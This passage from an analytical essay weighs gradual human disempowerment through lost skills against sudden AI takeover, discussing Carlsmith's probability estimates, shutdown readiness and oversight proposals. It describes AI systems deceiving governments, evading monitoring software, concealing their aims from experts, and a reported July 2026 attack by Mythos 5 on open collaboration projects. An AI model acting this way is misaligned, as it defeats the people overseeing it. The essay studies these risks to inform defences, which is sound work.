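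The most important difference is that writing and calculators cannot act. A society could not have lost control to them, however much its citizens forgot, so their harmless history is weak evidence about systems that can carry out plans. Bureaucracies and armies are a better comparison because they do act, but they have always needed people to staff them. That need has helped people keep control, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove it.

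Lost skill therefore leads to lost control only if people stop both doing the work and checking it, experts lose their understanding along with everyone else, and something prevents a recovery. Existing evidence does not show that these conditions will be met, and the last depends on machines much more capable than Alombert thinks possible.

### Would the remedies also prevent a sudden takeover?

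If the inference holds even in part, it supplements the takeover argument with a route to losing control that does not require any system to have the wrong goal. The loss of knowledge would also make the original danger worse, because people who understand less are slower to notice and contain a failure. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power. If weaker oversight raised this to 50%, and nothing else changed, his estimate of the chance of a takeover would rise from 5.4% to about 6.8%.

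Preserving skills would lower that risk mainly by making it easier to switch systems off. A government that suspects its AI systems of deceiving it will hesitate to shut them down if hospitals, banks and power stations would stop as well. It can act sooner if staff there regularly practise working without AI, as Verdier's naval cadets practise under sail. Engineers who can still read the code of an AI company's monitoring software are also more likely to notice a system that is evading it. Both skills are more valuable for keeping control of AI than writing essays unaided, the kind of skill Alombert writes about most, though that may make pupils better citizens.

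Contributory institutions such as Wikipedia would also help, by giving many people the knowledge and standing to question a system's output. But they would be targets too. Mythos 5's failed attack in July 2026 was aimed at the kind of open collaboration that Alombert admires. A project that accepts contributions from anyone needs reliable ways to tell people from programs and enough skilled maintainers to review the contributions.

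Alombert and Giraud want AI companies to pay into a common fund for cultural work, but this could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on AI-generated wealth distributed by the state come to depend on the state, while the state depends less on them. A fund would be safer if its recipients also did work that the state or the companies could not easily do without.

Preserving human skills and building contributory institutions would not give an AI system the right goals. If a system could conceal its aims from the best experts and act faster than they could respond, their practice at working without it would come too late to help. Protection against such a system has to be in place before deployment, through better tests, stricter limits on what systems can access, or a decision not to build them. These measures would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because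 a system can pass every test of obedience and still take over the work that gave people their influence. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies that watch for smaller harms building up across society.
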